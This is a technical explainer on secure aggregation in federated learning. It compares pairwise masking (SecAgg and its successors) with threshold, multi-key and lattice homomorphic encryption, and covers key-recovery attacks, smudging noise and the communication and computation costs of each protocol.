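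Step 7 replaces the seeds of only one included participant, which is enough to hide everything but the sum. Suppose all three participants in the example are included, and participant 1's masks with participants 2 and 3 are truly random. The messages of participants 2 and 3 are then random and independent of each other, whatever mask those two share. Participant 1's message is the value that makes the three messages add up to the sum. The simulator can therefore fake all three messages from the sum alone, which is the replacement in step 9.

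This argument assumes the server sends everyone the same list in the fourth round. An honest participant uses that list to decide which kind of share to release, and has no other way to find out whose updates arrived. If the server told half the group that participant 3 had finished and the other half that it had dropped out, it could collect shares of both secrets without any honest participant breaking the rule. The version for malicious servers adds a round in which the participants sign the list they received.

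## Adding numbers under encryption, and who holds the key

With masking, the server learns the sum of the updates. Additive homomorphic encryption can hide even the sum, because the server adds ciphertexts and gets an encrypted total that it can't read without a decryption key. Participants no longer need masks that cancel, but someone has to hold the key, and a key that decrypts the total may also decrypt a single update.

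### Paillier's scheme

Pascal Paillier published the classic additive scheme in 1999. Its public key is a number N, the product of two large secret primes. To encrypt m, a participant picks a random number r and computes

(1 + N)^m · r^N  (mod N²)

When the server multiplies encryptions of m_1 and m_2, the exponents add, so the product is an encryption of m_1 + m_2. Anyone who knows the two primes can decrypt it.

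Newer systems mostly use lattice-based schemes. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues point out that these handle long vectors more efficiently and can compute more than sums. Cryptographers also expect these schemes to withstand quantum computers, which could factor N.

### A lattice scheme in small numbers

Suppose that all arithmetic wraps around at 1,000 and that everyone knows the number a = 7. A participant with the secret key s encrypts an input m by picking a small random error e and computing

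b = a·s + e + 100·m  (mod 1,000)

The factor 100 is the scale, which lifts the input clear of the error.

| Participant | Key | Error | Input | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 2 | 3 | 91 + 2 + 300 = 393 |
| 2 | 21 | −1 | 4 | 147 − 1 + 400 = 546 |

The server adds the ciphertexts and gets 939. The two keys add up to 34, and 939 − 7·34 = 701. Dividing by 100 and rounding gives 7, the sum of the inputs. The errors add up to 1, and rounding removes any total error below 50.

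Adding ciphertexts made with the same a adds the keys as well as the inputs, a property that some one-shot masking protocols also use. The summed key, 34, therefore decrypts the sum but neither input. Subtracting 7·34 = 238 from each ciphertext separately leaves 155 and 308, which round to 2 and 3, while the inputs were 3 and 4.

The error protects the key. Without it, participant 1's ciphertext would be 391, and anyone who knew the input could subtract 300 and divide 91 by 7 to get the key, 13. With the error, they would divide 93 by 7 and get 299 modulo 1,000. In this small example they could still try every likely error. Real schemes replace a, s and e with polynomials that have thousands of coefficients, so there are far too many combinations to try. Recovering s is then an instance of the ring learning with errors problem, for which nobody knows a feasible algorithm.

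### BFV and CKKS

Two lattice schemes are the most common in work on federated learning. BFV, named after Brakerski, Fan and Vercauteren, computes with whole numbers and rounds the error away, as in the example. The answer is exact as long as the error stays small and the total stays within range (0 to 9 in the example).

CKKS, named after Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song, leaves the error in the answer instead of rounding it away, so it would return 701 / 100 = 7.01. Model updates consist of fractions that a computer has already rounded, so a small additional error rarely matters, and a larger scale makes it smaller.

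Both schemes pack many values into one ciphertext. A polynomial with n coefficients can carry n whole numbers in BFV, and adding two ciphertexts adds all n pairs at once. The usual CKKS encoding carries only n/2 real numbers, because it also supports multiplying packed values position by position. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues need only sums, so they skip this encoding and place n values in a ciphertext under either scheme. With n = 8,192, an update with 16,384,000 entries fills 2,000 ciphertexts, or 4,000 with the usual CKKS encoding.

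### One key for everyone

The simplest arrangement gives the secret key to the party that adds the ciphertexts. Narasimhan (2026), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling*, includes this option in software that lets medical institutions fit a statistical model together. The aggregator is supposed to decrypt only the total, but the cryptography doesn't stop it from decrypting one institution's contribution. The encryption therefore protects the institutions from outsiders, but they have to trust the aggregator.

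Many systems instead give the same secret key to every participant and withhold it from the server. In Saengtong, Sinthong and Rattanavipanon (2026), *Exploring CKKS Parameter Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Learning*, a leader generates the keys and sends the secret one to all participants. The server computes a weighted average of the encrypted updates and returns it. Each participant can decrypt the result on its own, so one that loses its connection doesn't delay the others' decryption.

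This works if no participant helps the server and nobody can intercept another participant's ciphertexts. The server then learns only how long the updates are, as Morona-Mínguez and colleagues explain, and participants learn only what they can infer from the average. But a single bank that passes the key to the server exposes the updates of all the others. If the server has stored earlier ciphertexts, it can decrypt those too, even with a key stolen years later.

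Saengtong and colleagues assume that all participants are honest, because organisations subject to privacy law have little reason to cheat. Even if they are right about the organisations, an intruder needs to break into only one, and will probably choose the one with the weakest security. The assumption fails altogether when the participants are phones, because the server could enrol a phone it controls.

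### Splitting the key

Threshold encryption removes the shared secret. Mouchet and colleagues published one such design in 2021, and the software libraries Lattigo and OpenFHE support it. Each participant i picks its own secret s_i, and the decryption key is the sum of these secrets, which nobody computes. Each participant publishes −a·s_i plus a small error, and the published values add up to a collective public key. Everyone encrypts with it, and the server adds the ciphertexts.

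To decrypt the total, each participant computes the part of the calculation that depends on its own s_i, adds noise and publishes the result, called a partial decryption. Combining all the partial decryptions reveals the sum. A server that colludes with nine of ten hospitals can't decrypt the tenth hospital's update because it lacks that hospital's secret. But once it sees the sum, it can subtract the other nine updates to find the tenth.

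If decryption requires every hospital's secret, one absent hospital blocks the result. *HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, 2026) uses a variant that divides the key so that any t participants, but no fewer, can decrypt. Lowering t allows decryption with more participants absent, but it also lets a smaller group collude to decrypt.

Kanpak and colleagues note that during key setup, a participant who waits for the others to publish their contributions can choose its own to cancel theirs. It then holds the complete secret for the collective key. The others notice only when decryption fails, after they have already sent their updates. To prevent this, every participant first commits to its contribution and reveals it afterwards, which takes one extra round.

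### Separate keys

In a threshold scheme, the group of participants is fixed when they set up the key. In a multi-key scheme, participants generate their keys independently, and newcomers can join while the computation is under way. The participants still have to decrypt the result jointly, because it is encrypted under all of their keys.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Application to Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, found a serious flaw in the leading multi-key versions of BFV and CKKS. In the small example, participant 1 has to contribute 7·13 = 91, give or take a little noise, to decrypt the sum. But the server still has participant 1's original ciphertext, 393, so it can subtract 91 to get 302 and read the input, 3.

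The server can do this without colluders and without breaking any rule. So when participants are honest, these schemes protect an update less well than a single shared key that the server doesn't have. Wu and colleagues repair the schemes by having each participant add an encrypted random mask, which disappears only when everyone's partial decryptions are combined. With multi-key CKKS, this less than doubles the running time and traffic of federated learning.

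Morona-Mínguez and colleagues prevent the same leak with a simpler design that supports only sums and averages. During setup, the participants agree on random numbers that add up to zero, and each adds one of them to its encryption key. If these numbers are 50 and −50, the encryption keys become 63 and −29, and the ciphertexts become 743 and 196, which still add up to 939. Subtracting the participants' decryption contributions, which are still 91 and 147, leaves 701. If the server subtracts 91 from participant 1's ciphertext alone, it gets 652, which is the input plus a mask of 7·50 = 350.

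The 350 works as a pairwise mask, and nothing cancels it if participant 2 drops out. The protocol has no recovery step like SecAgg's, so it is better suited to hospitals that can repeat a failed round than to phones.

### The trust assumptions beside those of masking

| Design | Who can open a single update | Who must help to obtain the sum |
|---|---|---|
| One key shared by all participants | the server with any one participant | any one participant |
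| Threshold key, all needed | the server with all other participants, by subtraction | all participants |
| Threshold key, t needed | the server with any t participants | any t participants |
| Separate keys with masks | the server with all other participants, by subtraction | all participants |
| SecAgg | the server with any t participants | any t participants |

A threshold key that needs t participants to decrypt has the same trade-off between collusion and dropouts as SecAgg. In SecAgg, the server removes the last masks and sees the sum. Holders of a threshold key can instead keep the sum from the server by sending their partial decryptions to another key holder. They can also reuse their keys for many rounds, while SecAgg needs new secrets each round.

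Threshold encryption depends heavily on the server's honesty during decryption. Participants are supposed to help decrypt the sum, but a malicious server could give them one hospital's encrypted update instead. Kanpak and colleagues prove that participants can't recognize the swap from the ciphertext alone, because doing so would require breaking the encryption. To detect it, they would have to recompute the server's work or demand a proof that it was done correctly.

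### When a decrypted result gives away the key

Cryptographers usually test encryption with a game called IND-CPA, short for indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack. The attacker picks two messages and receives an encryption of one of them. The scheme passes if no feasible attacker can guess which one was encrypted noticeably better than chance. BFV and CKKS both pass, assuming ring learning with errors is hard.

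The attacker in this game never sees a decrypted result. Collaborative training produces one in every round, and in 2021 Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio showed that seeing such results can let an attacker recover a CKKS key. In the example, CKKS returns 7.01, so anyone who sees the result knows that the subtraction left 701. The server also knows the encrypted sum, 939. The difference is 238, and dividing it by 7 gives the key, 34. The error normally prevents this division, but 701 includes the error, so subtracting it removes the error too. Real CKKS uses polynomials, so the attacker solves a system of linear equations instead of doing a single division.

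In the example, the key 34 decrypts only the sum. With a shared or collective key, all participants encrypt with the same key, so the attack would reveal every update.

Li and Micciancio proposed a stronger test, IND-CPA-D, which plain CKKS fails. In this test the attacker may also request decryptions, but only of honestly made ciphertexts and the results of valid computations on them. For aggregation, as Morona-Mínguez and colleagues put it, someone who knows all the updates can already compute their sum, so seeing the decrypted sum should tell them nothing more.

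In 2024, Checri and colleagues and Cheon and colleagues separately recovered keys from several mainstream libraries for exact schemes such as BFV, which had seemed safe because it returns 7 and not 7.01. The attacks work when decryption has a noticeable chance of giving a wrong answer. In the example, a total error of 60 would turn 7 into 8, so an attacker who sees a wrong answer learns that the error was large. With enough such observations, the attacker can work out the error and then the key, as before. Both groups found threshold schemes especially exposed, because participants see decrypted results without having the key and also see one another's partial decryptions.

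### Smudging noise and its price

The standard defence is to add a large random number during decryption to hide the ciphertext's own error. Suppose that error is either 0 or 3. If a participant adds a random number from 1 to 10, the total reveals the error 30% of the time. For example, a total above 10 is possible only if the error is 3. With a random number from 1 to 3,000, the total reveals the error 0.1% of the time.

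Cryptographers call this smudging noise. The usual rule, which Checri and colleagues recommend, sets its variance at 2^λ times that of the ciphertext's error, where λ is the desired security level in bits. For λ = 128, a typical smudging value is 2^64 times as large as a typical error. The rule uses variance because an attacker may be able to average out the noise over many results, and the number of results needed grows with the square of the noise's size.

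The modulus, which is 1,000 in the example, has to leave room for all this. The formulas of Morona-Mínguez and colleagues show how much when 32 participants use threshold BFV for 20-bit values, with n = 8,192:

| Part of the modulus | Bits |
|---|---|
| The value, with a margin for rounding | 21 |
| Ordinary errors, after adding 32 ciphertexts | 28 |
| Smudging noise from 32 participants | 69 |
| Total | 118 |

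The implementation uses a 120-bit modulus. A ciphertext in this scheme contains two 120-bit numbers for each value, so a participant sends 240 bits to convey a 20-bit value. The smudging noise is also too large for a processor's normal 64-bit arithmetic, which complicates the software.

A larger modulus also requires longer polynomials, because the lattice problem becomes easier to solve if the modulus grows while the encryption errors stay the same size. Designers look up safe combinations of modulus, error size and polynomial length in published guidelines. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues still use the 2024 edition by Bossuat and colleagues for their 128-bit security level, and a parameter set in an attack paper from October 2026 comes from the same edition. The guidelines are based on the best attacks known at the time, so a better lattice attack would increase every overhead given here.

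Checri and colleagues expected smudging to hurt CKKS more than BFV, because CKKS can't round the noise away and may lose precision. Morona-Mínguez, Pedrouzo-Ulloa and Pérez-González (2024) disagree for averaging in *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation*. CKKS can use a larger scale to keep the answer above the noise, and BFV needs a larger modulus for the same reason. In their comparison, the two schemes need about the same modulus at moderate precision, and CKKS needs a smaller one at very high precision. That advantage comes from a rounding error in the standard BFV decryption formula and mostly disappears if BFV uses a slightly different formula.

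Practical systems don't always add as much smudging noise as the rule requires. In the system of Kanpak and colleagues, organisations combine parts of a classifier under threshold CKKS and jointly decrypt only its predictions. The implementation adds smudging noise only eight times as large as the error of a fresh ciphertext, a value that the software library uses in its own tests. At the scale Kanpak and colleagues chose, noise that met the rule would erase the prediction. They state that their security proof therefore doesn't cover the configuration they measured.

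Kanpak and colleagues also estimate that a participant who colludes with the server and repeats one query about 500,000 times could average the noise away and recover the key. They recommend refusing repeated queries and raising the noise to about 2^25. This is still far less noise than the rule requires, but it makes the averaging attack impractical and leaves enough precision to read a predicted label. A model update needs many more correct digits than a label does, so the same compromise would be harder in ordinary training.

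### Cancelling the error

Smudging noise has to be large because nobody knows the error it hides. In a threshold scheme, part of that error comes from the collective public key, to which every participant contributed a secret piece. But if participants encrypt with their own secret keys, each one knows exactly which errors it added.

The 2026 protocol of Morona-Mínguez and colleagues, in which random numbers add up to zero, uses this. During decryption, each participant removes the old error from its ciphertext and adds a new one of ordinary size. In the example, participant 1 contributes 91 + 2 + 1 = 94, where 2 is its old error and 1 is the new one. Participant 2 contributes 147 − 1 + 2 = 148. The server computes 939 − 94 − 148 = 697, which rounds to 7.

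CKKS would return 6.97, and an attacker could again subtract 697 from 939 to get 242. This is no longer a multiple of 7, because it contains both the old and new errors. The attacker would again have to solve the original lattice problem, and the new errors don't have to be enormous to keep it hard.

The modulus no longer needs the 69 bits for smudging noise or most of the bits for ordinary errors. For 21-bit values and 32 participants, the implementation uses a 42-bit modulus. All participants also use the same *a*, so a ciphertext needs only one number per value. Each participant therefore sends 42 bits per value, compared with 240 in the threshold scheme.

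In return, participants must store their errors until the round ends, and they must never reuse the same *a* with the same key. If they did, the difference between the two ciphertexts would reveal how an input had changed, as with a reused mask.

### If the server never sees a result

Whether encryption needs to meet IND-CPA-D depends on who sees the decrypted results. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues consider IND-CPA sufficient when participants share one key, decrypt the average themselves and never show it to the server. The server then has ciphertexts but no decrypted results to compare them with, and the participants have no reason to attack the encryption because they already have the key.

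This argument is sound, but its condition is easy to break. Participants may send the server the final model so that it can test or distribute it. If they used CKKS and the model they send includes the decryption error, the server can compare it with the last encrypted sum, recover the shared key and decrypt every update it has stored. The condition is even harder to meet in a threshold scheme, because participants see results without holding the whole key, and one of them may be working with the server.

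Alexandru, Micciancio and colleagues argued in 2024 that IND-CPA-D demands too much, because it requires enough noise for every computation the parameters allow, when an application may need only one. They proposed an application-aware version in which the parties agree on the computation in advance. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues adopt this version for averaging, where the server only adds a known number of ciphertexts. The application-aware version relies on everyone keeping to the agreed computation, so it offers no assurance against a malicious server.

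A malicious server may be able to learn the secret key without seeing any decrypted results. *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity* (Bian, Choe and colleagues, 2026) studies servers that see only whether the key holder accepts a result or asks for a new one. Many programs reject values outside a plausible range, so a server that returns manipulated ciphertexts can learn a little about the key from each reaction. The attack recovered complete keys after about 6,800 reactions for n = 4,096 and about 109,000 for n = 65,536. It doesn't break the underlying lattice problem or IND-CPA security. IND-CPA-D doesn't cover the attack because that test allows only honestly made ciphertexts.

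The attack needs public keys for rearranging the values inside a ciphertext. A server that only adds doesn't need them, so participants can refuse to supply them. This defence is incomplete because Bian and colleagues also describe older attacks on BFV that use failed decryptions of slightly altered ciphertexts. Hospitals whose training rounds failed thousands of times would probably become suspicious, but software that retries automatically might not alert anyone.

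## What masking costs and how later protocols reduce it

Under SecAgg, participants send and receive more data than in ordinary federated learning. They also spend time computing masks, and the server spends time removing them. Participants have to stay online for four rounds of messages, whereas ordinary training needs a single upload.

Later protocols often reduce one of these overheads by increasing another or shifting it to another party, so a single speed-up figure can be misleading.

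### How much data participants send

Bonawitz and colleagues count everything that a participant sends or receives in the honest-but-curious version. With n participants, this comes to 2n public keys (two of its own and two from each of the others), 4(n − 1) encrypted shares on their way to or from the others, and n shares in the last round. Each key or share takes 256 bits. The masked update has m entries of b bits, where b is large enough to hold the sum. The total in bits is

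256·(7n − 4) + m·b

Suppose 1,024 participants each have an update with 2^20 (about a million) 16-bit entries. The sum of 1,024 such entries can take up 26 bits, so b = 26.

| | Megabytes | Relative to the unprotected update |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected update | 2.10 | 1 |
| Keys and shares | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Masked update | 3.41 | 1.62 |
| Total with SecAgg | 3.64 | 1.73 |

Most of the overhead comes from the ten extra bits each entry needs to hold the sum, which any protocol that masks each entry modulo R must send. The keys and shares add little here, but their total size grows with the number of participants, not the length of the update. With 16,384 participants, the same update expands 3.62-fold, and keys and shares make up almost half of the traffic. If the update is also 16 times as long, the expansion falls to 1.98-fold.

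### Why dropouts slow the server down

Bonawitz and colleagues timed a prototype in 2017 on a single processor core, with updates of 100,000 entries and without counting network delays. The results are now mainly useful as a baseline. Each participant computed for 0.85 seconds in a group of 500, and for 1.7 seconds in a group of 1,000. The server's time depended heavily on dropouts:

| Participants | No dropouts | 10% drop out | 30% drop out |
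|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 s | 62 s | 143 s |
| 1,000 | 5 s | 181 s | 414 s |

The server spends almost all of this time expanding seeds into masks. If d of n participants drop out, it has to compute n − d self-masks, one for each participant who finishes, and d·(n − d) pairwise masks, one for each pair of a finisher and a dropout.

In a group of 500, this makes 500 masks with no dropouts, 22,950 with 10% and 52,850 with 30%. Going from 10% to 30% multiplies both the number of masks and the measured time by 2.3. A faster pseudorandom generator would shorten all the times in the table, but at a fixed dropout rate the number of masks would still grow with the square of the group size.

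In the prototype, all dropouts happened between distributing the shares and sending the masked update, when a dropout creates the most work. Real phones also drop out earlier or later.

### The cost of waiting

When Bonawitz and colleagues ran the protocol between distant data centres, participants took an average of 13 seconds to complete it in a group of 500 and 23 seconds in a group of 1,000. Computation took up little of this time. In each round, the server has to wait for the slower participants before it can send anyone the next message.

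Phones make the wait longer because they aren't all available at the same time. In *Willow*, Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues (2024) give the example of devices that check in at ten per second. Gathering 10,000 of them takes over 15 minutes, and the first may have left before the last arrive.

Long protocols can also bias the model. *Flamingo* (Ma, Woods and colleagues, 2023) points out that every additional round filters out devices that are weak or poorly connected. The sum then over-represents people with fast phones and reliable networks.

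### Masks shared with a few neighbours

In SecAgg, every participant shares a mask with every other. In 2020, James Bell and colleagues published a variant, usually called SecAgg+, in which each participant shares masks only with a small number of neighbours. As Ma and colleagues describe it, each participant picks some others at random, and two participants are neighbours if either picked the other. Participants also give shares of their secrets only to their neighbours. The number of neighbours needs to grow only with the logarithm of the group size.

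Suppose each of 500 participants has 50 neighbours and 10% of the group drop out. Each missing participant has about 45 neighbours left, so the server computes about 2,250 pairwise masks and 450 self-masks. The total is about 2,700, compared with 22,950 if every participant were paired with every other.

*OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024) reports timings for both protocols in a simulated network with 1,000 participants, no dropouts and, in SecAgg+, 50 neighbours per participant. SecAgg+ cut the server's time from 71 seconds to 10, and each participant's from 5.7 seconds to 0.15. Each update had only one entry, so these figures mostly reflect the time spent handling keys and shares. SecAgg+ does not reduce the number of rounds, and participants still have to stay online.

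The protection now depends on which participants share masks. If dropouts and colluders split the remaining participants into two groups with no masks shared between them, the masks cancel within each group and the server obtains each group's sum instead of only the total. Choosing neighbours at random makes this very unlikely, as long as the server reports dropouts honestly.

A malicious server can choose which participants to declare missing. SecAgg+ has a version for this case, but its guarantee still allows the attacker to learn the sums for several large subsets of participants. Ma and colleagues calculate that with 5,000 participants, of whom 20% collude and another 20% drop out, the attacker could learn two separate sums.

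### Masks recovered as a sum

SecAgg+ reduces the number of masks that the server has to rebuild. *LightSecAgg* (So et al., 2022) avoids rebuilding individual masks by using the fact that adding the Shamir shares of two secrets gives shares of their sum.

In the earlier example of secret sharing, the secret 5 had the shares 8, 11 and 14, which lie on the line 5 + 3z. Suppose a second participant has the secret 7 and the shares 9, 11 and 13, which lie on the line 7 + 2z. Each of the three holders adds its two shares, to get 17, 22 and 27. These results lie on the line 12 + 5z, so anyone with two of them can compute the sum 12, but not the 5 or the 7.

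In LightSecAgg, each participant picks one mask, gives every other participant a secret share of it, and sends the server its masked update. The server then announces whose updates arrived. Each remaining participant adds up its shares of those senders' masks and sends the server the total. The server decodes the sum of the masks from these totals in one step. If a participant drops out, the others leave the shares of its mask out of the addition, so a dropout causes the server no extra work.

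SecAgg's shares are short because they are shares of keys and seeds. A mask is as long as the update, so sending everyone a full-length share of it would take far too much data. LightSecAgg therefore cuts the mask into blocks and hides several of them in one polynomial, which makes each share only as long as a block. Suppose 30 of 100 participants may collude and another 30 may drop out. Then 70 shares must be enough for decoding, while 30 must reveal nothing, which leaves room for 70 − 30 = 40 blocks. Each share is a fortieth as long as the update, and the 100 shares together are 2.5 times its length.

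This saves server time but uses more of the participants' bandwidth. Participants can send the shares before they start training, when the delay matters less, but someone on a metered connection still pays for them. The protocol also assumes that the server and the participants are honest-but-curious.

### A set-up that lasts for many rounds

Each run of SecAgg or SecAgg+ produces one sum. Training may need thousands of sums, and participants have to repeat the whole set-up for each one because they can't safely reuse their secrets.

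Flamingo, the protocol by Ma and colleagues, lets participants reuse the set-up across rounds. Each pair of neighbours derives a new seed for every round from a long-term shared secret. Learning one round's seed reveals neither the secret nor the seeds for other rounds. Participants also compute their own neighbours for each round, so they don't have to negotiate this through the server.

In Flamingo, a protocol by Ma and colleagues, a small, randomly chosen committee of participants, called decryptors, helps the server remove the masks. Everyone else sends one message per sum and can then leave. In a test with ten consecutive sums, Flamingo was three times as fast as SecAgg+, including Flamingo's one-time set-up. Training a neural network to recognise handwritten characters from EMNIST took about 40 minutes with Flamingo, compared with roughly three and a half hours for SecAgg+ to reach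 the same accuracy.

Flamingo also offers a stronger guarantee than SecAgg+ against a malicious server. If at most 10% of 1,000 selected participants drop out and at most 10% collude, the server learns a single sum that includes at least 800 of the updates, and this holds throughout training.

All of this requires that fewer than a third of the committee of decryptors be dishonest or absent. In a committee of 50, 17 dishonest members are enough to break this assumption, whereas an attacker needs hundreds of colluders in SecAgg with 1,000 participants and t = 667. Choosing the committee at random protects it, because someone who controls 1% of all devices has almost no chance of controlling a third of the committee. The proof covers attackers who choose their devices in advance, but not those who can see the list of decryptors and then break into their phones.

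Flamingo also requires a fixed population of participants with registered keys. Bell-Clark and colleagues add that the participants for each round are chosen in advance, and many of them must be online when the round begins. Hospitals could meet these conditions more easily than phones.

### One message and no set-up

The next protocols let participants send one message without preparing anything with the others beforehand. They rely on key addition, described earlier for lattice encryption. Each participant encrypts a long update under a short key. The server adds the encrypted updates and needs only the sum of the keys to decrypt the total. The committee therefore handles keys of a fixed length, however long the updates are.

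The 2023 protocol LERNA already worked this way, but with a fixed committee of about 16,000 members. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou estimate that, with 20,000 participants and 50,000 entries, each LERNA participant sends about 2 gigabytes during set-up and 0.91 megabytes per round afterwards. In their own protocol, OPA, each participant sends 2.36 megabytes per round with no set-up, so LERNA participants send less data in total only if they all take part in more than 1,300 rounds.

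In OPA, presented at CRYPTO 2025, each participant expands a fresh key into a mask, using a generator for which the sum of two masks is, apart from a small rounding error, the mask for the sum of their keys. The participant sends the server its masked update and encrypted shares of the key for the members of a committee. Each member adds the shares it receives, as in LightSecAgg, and sends the total to the server. The server uses these totals to rebuild the sum of the keys, expands it into the sum of the masks and subtracts that from the sum of the masked updates. Like participants, committee members send only one message, and they don't have to store anything afterwards, so every round can have a new committee.

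In the test with 1,000 participants and one-entry updates, OPA's server needed 0.31 seconds, compared with 71 for SecAgg and 10 for SecAgg+. These ratios are weak evidence of how the protocols compare on real models, because Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou compare running times only for updates of up to 1,000 entries. At 1,000 entries, Flamingo was still faster for participants in small groups. OPA's generator is slow for long updates because every entry of the mask combines all 2,048 numbers in the key. *DisAgg* reports that OPA took 298 seconds with 100,000 participants and 100,000-entry updates. At 1.1 million entries, OPA needed too much memory to be included in the comparison.

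OPA's security proof covers a malicious server if fewer than a third of the committee members are dishonest or absent and participants sign their messages with registered keys. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou also describe, but have not implemented, proofs that would expose malformed messages from dishonest participants.

### Encrypting the key instead of sharing it

Willow, also presented at CRYPTO 2025, uses the same idea but doesn't split the key into shares. The committee creates a threshold encryption key. Each participant encrypts its update under a fresh lattice key and encrypts that lattice key under the committee's key, so the size of its message doesn't depend on the number of committee members. The server adds up each kind of ciphertext, and the committee decrypts only the sum of the lattice keys.

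Participants can send their messages at any time, without registering a key or knowing who else is taking part. They need only the committee's public key, which they can download once and reuse. This removes the 15-minute wait in the example above and suits statistics that a company collects over a week.

Bell-Clark and colleagues tested Willow on much longer updates than most of its predecessors:

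| Entries | Participant uploads | Size of the same entries at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 53 KB | 2 KB |
| 100,000 | 494 KB | 200 KB |
| 10 million | 38 MB | 20 MB |

Willow's overhead is very large for short updates, because every message carries an encrypted key, but modest for long ones. For 100,000 entries and 1,000 participants, the SecAgg formula gives 549 kilobytes. Willow needs about the same amount of data but sends it in one message.

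In exchange for this convenience, Willow requires each participant to give a zero-knowledge proof that it knows the key it encrypted. Without the proof, a dishonest participant working with the server could build its encrypted key out of other participants' keys, so that the sum reveals a single participant's key. Creating the proof takes up to 1.8 seconds and checking it up to 0.4 seconds per participant, whereas Flamingo's server spends about 2.5 milliseconds on each participant in total.

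The proof concerns only the key, so a phone can prepare it before training, and the server can check many proofs in parallel. Bell-Clark and colleagues estimate that adding up ten million entries from each of a million participants would cost less than 50 US cents in processor time. That estimate excludes data transfer, and the participants would have to upload about 38 terabytes in total.

Committee members have more to do than in OPA. They must hold their secrets from before the collection starts until it ends, then take part in at least two rounds of decryption. More than half of them must be honest. If the server may be malicious, a second group, the verifiers, must also check that the sum counts each contribution only once. The same people can fill both roles. Because participants don't need registered identities, a malicious server can invent participants. Willow suggests adding noise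 to the sum to limit what the server gains from this.

### Checking millions of contributions

In Willow, the verifiers' total work grows with the number of participants, because together they must check every proof. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) has the server do this work and prove that it did it correctly. It uses proof-carrying data, a technique in which each new proof covers both the latest step of a computation and the validity of the previous proof. This lets the server add contributions as they arrive and keep a single proof for all of them.

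With 8 million participants, this proof is smaller than 60 kilobytes, and a committee member can check it in under a second, about 100,000 times faster than in Willow. The server also has to store only 4 bytes per participant instead of 1.5 kilobytes, for a total of 32 megabytes instead of 12 gigabytes. Hafezi and colleagues also close a gap in Willow's security proof. The decryptors are still necessary because a proof of correct addition doesn't decrypt anything.

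### Sharing the update itself

DisAgg, published in 2026, goes back to a simpler idea. Each participant splits its update into shares instead of masking it or encrypting it under summable keys. Participants send these shares, packed into blocks as in LightSecAgg, to a committee of participants called aggregators. The aggregators add the shares and return the results to the server, which decodes the sum of the updates.

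This replaces OPA's expensive generator with ordinary secret sharing, but the committee now handles whole updates instead of short keys. The times that *DisAgg* reports for 100,000 participants and 100,000 entries show where the work goes:

| Seconds | OPA | DisAgg |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | 51.0 | 14.0 |
| Participant, communication | 6.9 | 13.6 |
| Participant, computation | 27.8 | 6.2 |
| Committee member, communication | 1.2 | 3.7 |
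| Committee member, computation | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| Server, computation | 211.2 | 8.9 |
| Total | 298.3 | 65.3 |

The server saves over 200 seconds, while each committee member computes for 19 seconds instead of less than one. The communication times are estimates that assume typical 5G connections for all participants. In a training run with 100 participants, 10 of them on slow 3G connections, DisAgg was slower than OPA if the server waited for everyone. It was faster if the server treated the slow participants as dropouts, but this lowered the model's accuracy by about 1.5%.

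The load on aggregators limits how far the design can scale. For a million participants and a million entries, *DisAgg* calculates that the fastest arrangement would require each aggregator to download over 12 gigabytes per round, compared with 32 megabytes for a committee member in OPA. A larger committee could reduce this to 269 megabytes and still be three times as fast as OPA, but few phone owners would accept even that much.

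DisAgg also assumes an honest-but-curious server, which is a weaker attacker than OPA or Willow protects against. Its shares hide the update even from colluding aggregators with unlimited computing power, as long as not too many collude. But the server relays all the shares in encrypted form, so hiding the update from the server still depends on the encryption.

### The protocols side by side

The largest updates in the following table come from the tests described above and from the comparison in *DisAgg*. *DisAgg* ran SecAgg+ and LightSecAgg on up to 10,000 entries, and used OPA and DisAgg to train models with up to 297,000 weights. "Messages" is the number of messages that a participant outside any committee must send for each sum.

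| Protocol | Messages | What the participant sends besides the update | Server's work to remove the masks | Adversary and main condition | Largest update tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecAgg | 4 | keys and shares for everyone | one mask per finisher, plus one for every pair of a dropout and a finisher | honest-but-curious; malicious with an extra round and registered keys | 100,000 entries |
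| SecAgg+ | 4 | keys and shares for its neighbours | as SecAgg, but only for pairs of neighbours | as SecAgg, but a malicious server may learn several partial sums | 10,000 entries |
| LightSecAgg | 3 | shares of a full-length mask | decodes one summed mask | honest-but-curious | 10,000 entries |
| Flamingo | 1 after set-up | encrypted material for removing its masks | as SecAgg+ | malicious; under a third of the committee dishonest or absent | networks for EMNIST and CIFAR-100 |
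| OPA | 1 | shares of a short key | expands one summed key | malicious; under a third of the committee dishonest or absent | 297,000 entries |
| Willow and WillowFold | 1 | an encrypted key and a proof | checks proofs, then decrypts with one summed key | malicious; most committee members honest | 10 million entries (Willow) |
| DisAgg | 1, plus a public key | nothing else, but the update travels as shares | none; decodes the sum directly | honest-but-curious server; limited number of colluding aggregators | 297,000 entries |

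## What homomorphic encryption costs

In the SecAgg example above, masking made the update 1.62 times as large. In work published in 2026, homomorphic encryption made updates from about 1.3 to more than 70,000 times as large. The difference comes mostly from how many numbers the software puts into each ciphertext.

### Where the bytes come from

A lattice ciphertext normally consists of two polynomials, each with n coefficients below the modulus q. It therefore takes up 2·n·log₂ q bits, whether it carries one value or thousands.

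Böhm, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Resource Cost of Fully Homomorphic Encryption in Quantum Federated Learning*, used the default CKKS setting of a popular software library. It has n = 8,192 and four primes of 60, 40, 40 and 60 bits, whose product is the full modulus. The last prime appears only in auxiliary keys, so a fresh ciphertext has a modulus of 140 bits and a size of

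2 × 8,192 × 140 bits = 2,293,760 bits = 280 KiB

where 1 KiB is 1,024 bytes. The usual CKKS encoding fits 4,096 values into it. Unprotected, they would take up 16 KiB as 32-bit numbers, so the expansion is 17.5-fold. If the software puts only one 4-byte value into each ciphertext, the expansion is 71,680-fold.

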